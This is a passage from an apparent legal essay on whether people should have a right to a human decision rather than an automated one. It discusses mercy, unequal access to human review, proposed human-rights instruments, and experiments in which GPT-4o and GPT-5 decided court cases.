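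Henderson and Brennan-Marquez connect the idea with mercy in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023). They argue that a judge who could stand in the defendant's place is more likely to show mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Huq had rejected mercy as a foundation for the right because nobody is entitled to it. But a person can have a right to ask for something without a right to receive it. A prisoner may petition for a pardon that the governor is free to refuse, and a defendant might likewise have a right to a judge who is capable of mercy.

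All of this requires a judge who actually makes the decision. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, examine systems in which a human only appears to decide. This appearance confuses the people affected, which makes it harder for them to contest the result. It also keeps the public from asking whether it wants automation in that field. A court whose judge signs 200 software-generated orders without reading them may be worse in these respects than one that openly lets the software decide.

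### Who would get the human

Rich people already avoid many automated decisions. In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque uses the title phrase for the unearned ability to bypass AI and get personal treatment from a human. In one of her examples, predictive software may flag poor families for possible child mistreatment when they seek mental health care through Medicaid, the public insurance programme. Families who pay a private therapist for the same condition never enter the data. Lévesque finds similar divisions in legal services, where people with money hire a lawyer and others rely on software, and on social media, where prominent users get human reviewers.

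A legal right could reduce this inequality by giving everyone what some people now buy. But it could also increase it, because an opt-out helps those who read the notice and have time for a slower procedure. Huq's suspicion about who appeals applies here too. If 80% of well-off applicants and 20% of poor ones asked for a human, and human review helped, the right would widen the gap between them. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring human review of every serious refusal, whether or not the applicant asks for it, but that would be much more expensive.

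Wealthy people's privilege is being able to choose between a human and a machine, and sometimes they choose the machine. Lévesque also describes travellers who pay $100 and pass a background check so that automated border controls can let them through quickly. A law that forced a human on everyone would give poor people equal treatment but not the ability to choose.

### A new human right

Yuval Shany, a professor of international law, makes the broadest claim for the right. In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) studies how lawmakers have justified new human rights by making moral claims, analysing the problem each right would address and pointing to broad political support. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, he finds that such moral claims already exist for a right to a human decision, including worries about arbitrary power, discrimination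 and decisions without empathy. He admits that the right is hard to derive from existing ones such as privacy or due process, so recognising it would mean creating a new one.

Support for the right is no longer only European. A 2021 Chinese law lets people reject decisions that are made solely by automated means and significantly affect their rights and interests. An African Union convention with a similar right came into force in June 2023. In *Is it time to reconsider our human rights* (Shany, 2025), the right is one of seven in a proposed international bill of rights for AI. It would let people opt out of fully automated decisions on important matters and keep access to human oversight and contact with other people.

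The demand for human control over decisions extends well beyond lawyers. On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). Oversight is a weaker requirement than a human decision in each case.

Shany calls his criteria mostly descriptive. They help predict whether states will recognise a right, but a right could meet all of them and still rest on poor arguments. There is also a dispute over whether anyone needs a right to a human decision. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2023), in *AI*, argues that existing laws can protect people from harmful algorithms if governments apply them effectively. That is plausible for discrimination, which the Finnish tribunal dealt with under ordinary equality law, but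 less plausible for someone whose only complaint is that no human considered the case.

### A right to a better decision

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He means more than statistical calibration, which the tool that jailed everyone in group A would satisfy. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of its industry. It should also be compatible with due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work.

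In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese interprets the underlying idea as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He expects people may one day demand machine decisions as a right. He argues that many already prefer automation, citing eBay, where customers who settle disputes through an automated system are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute. But eBay's customers can take their business elsewhere and usually risk no more than the price of a purchase, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of what defendants or benefit claimants would want.

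A right to the better decision also requires a way to measure which decision is better. Kleinberg and colleagues could measure how much better their algorithm was only because they had chosen missed court dates as the outcome to reduce. People disagree about what criminal sentencing and college admissions should aim for, and a right to the better decision gives a court no basis for choosing among those aims.

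Suppose an agency's software passes every audit but still wrongly refuses 2% of claimants. Huq would say that a mistake alone does not establish a legal or moral wrong, and that the question is whether the system was flawed. A claimant who can prove the mistake with one document would find this hard to accept. A right to a sound system and a right to contest its results protect against different failures, so Kaminski and Urban are right to want both.

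### When the machine can write reasons

In 2020, Huq saw no prospect that machines would answer ethical questions in the foreseeable future, and he relied on this limit, instead of a right, to keep them out of difficult trials. Language models can now argue a case, or read both sides' arguments and write a judgment.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested how such a judge would behave. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions of the case differed in whether they presented the defendant sympathetically and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy influenced the human judges, but precedent had little effect on them. The reverse was true of GPT-4o, even when it was instructed to decide more like a human judge. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they gave GPT-5 a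 dispute about which state's law governed a car accident. It reached the legally correct result every time, whereas federal judges had done so in about half of their decisions.

These results are striking for anyone who thought that only people could apply the law, but the cases had fixed facts, and the car accident case had an answer that the researchers could mark as correct. The results do not show how a model would assess a nervous witness or choose between two lawful sentences.

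Huq's technical boundary, which some people relied on to exclude machines from hard cases, has largely disappeared. Those people now need a moral argument of the kind he rejected, while anyone who shares his doubts about the right has to consider whether they would accept a machine's verdict in a murder trial.

Software can now take a defendant's excuse into account, which weakens the argument from participation. It can also give written reasons for a decision. Those reasons may not reveal what produced the decision, but a judge's reasons may not either, as the dispute over Loomis's sentence showed.

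In the war-crimes experiment, the judges responded to details that made the defendant sympathetic but had no bearing on the legal question. One can see this as mercy or as favouritism. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably regret the loss of such mercy. But an unsympathetic defendant with a good legal argument would do better with GPT-4o. A model can write a lenient judgment if instructed to. Whether that counts as mercy depends on whether mercy is a kind of outcome or something that one vulnerable person shows another.

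The worry about scale has become more serious, since a single model could decide cases in every court in a country and repeat the same mistake in all of them. Bloomberg Law's *AI can assist human judges but it can't replace them yet* reports that Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, has a related fear about what she calls model drift, in which a model built to follow human values may evolve in ways its designers would find deeply problematic. A court could reduce that risk by staying on one version of the model and testing each new one, but it would still depend on the company that supplies it.

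The argument from reversible roles still stands, because it does not depend on machines deciding badly. Human judges who use the same software do pose a problem for it, though. Smith's *No judicial drones* cites polls suggesting that judges around the world have begun to draft decisions with chatbots. A judge who forms a view and then asks for help with the wording still judges as one citizen among others. But if the model produces the conclusion first and the judge adopts it, the human involvement is only apparent, which is the problem Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser warn about.
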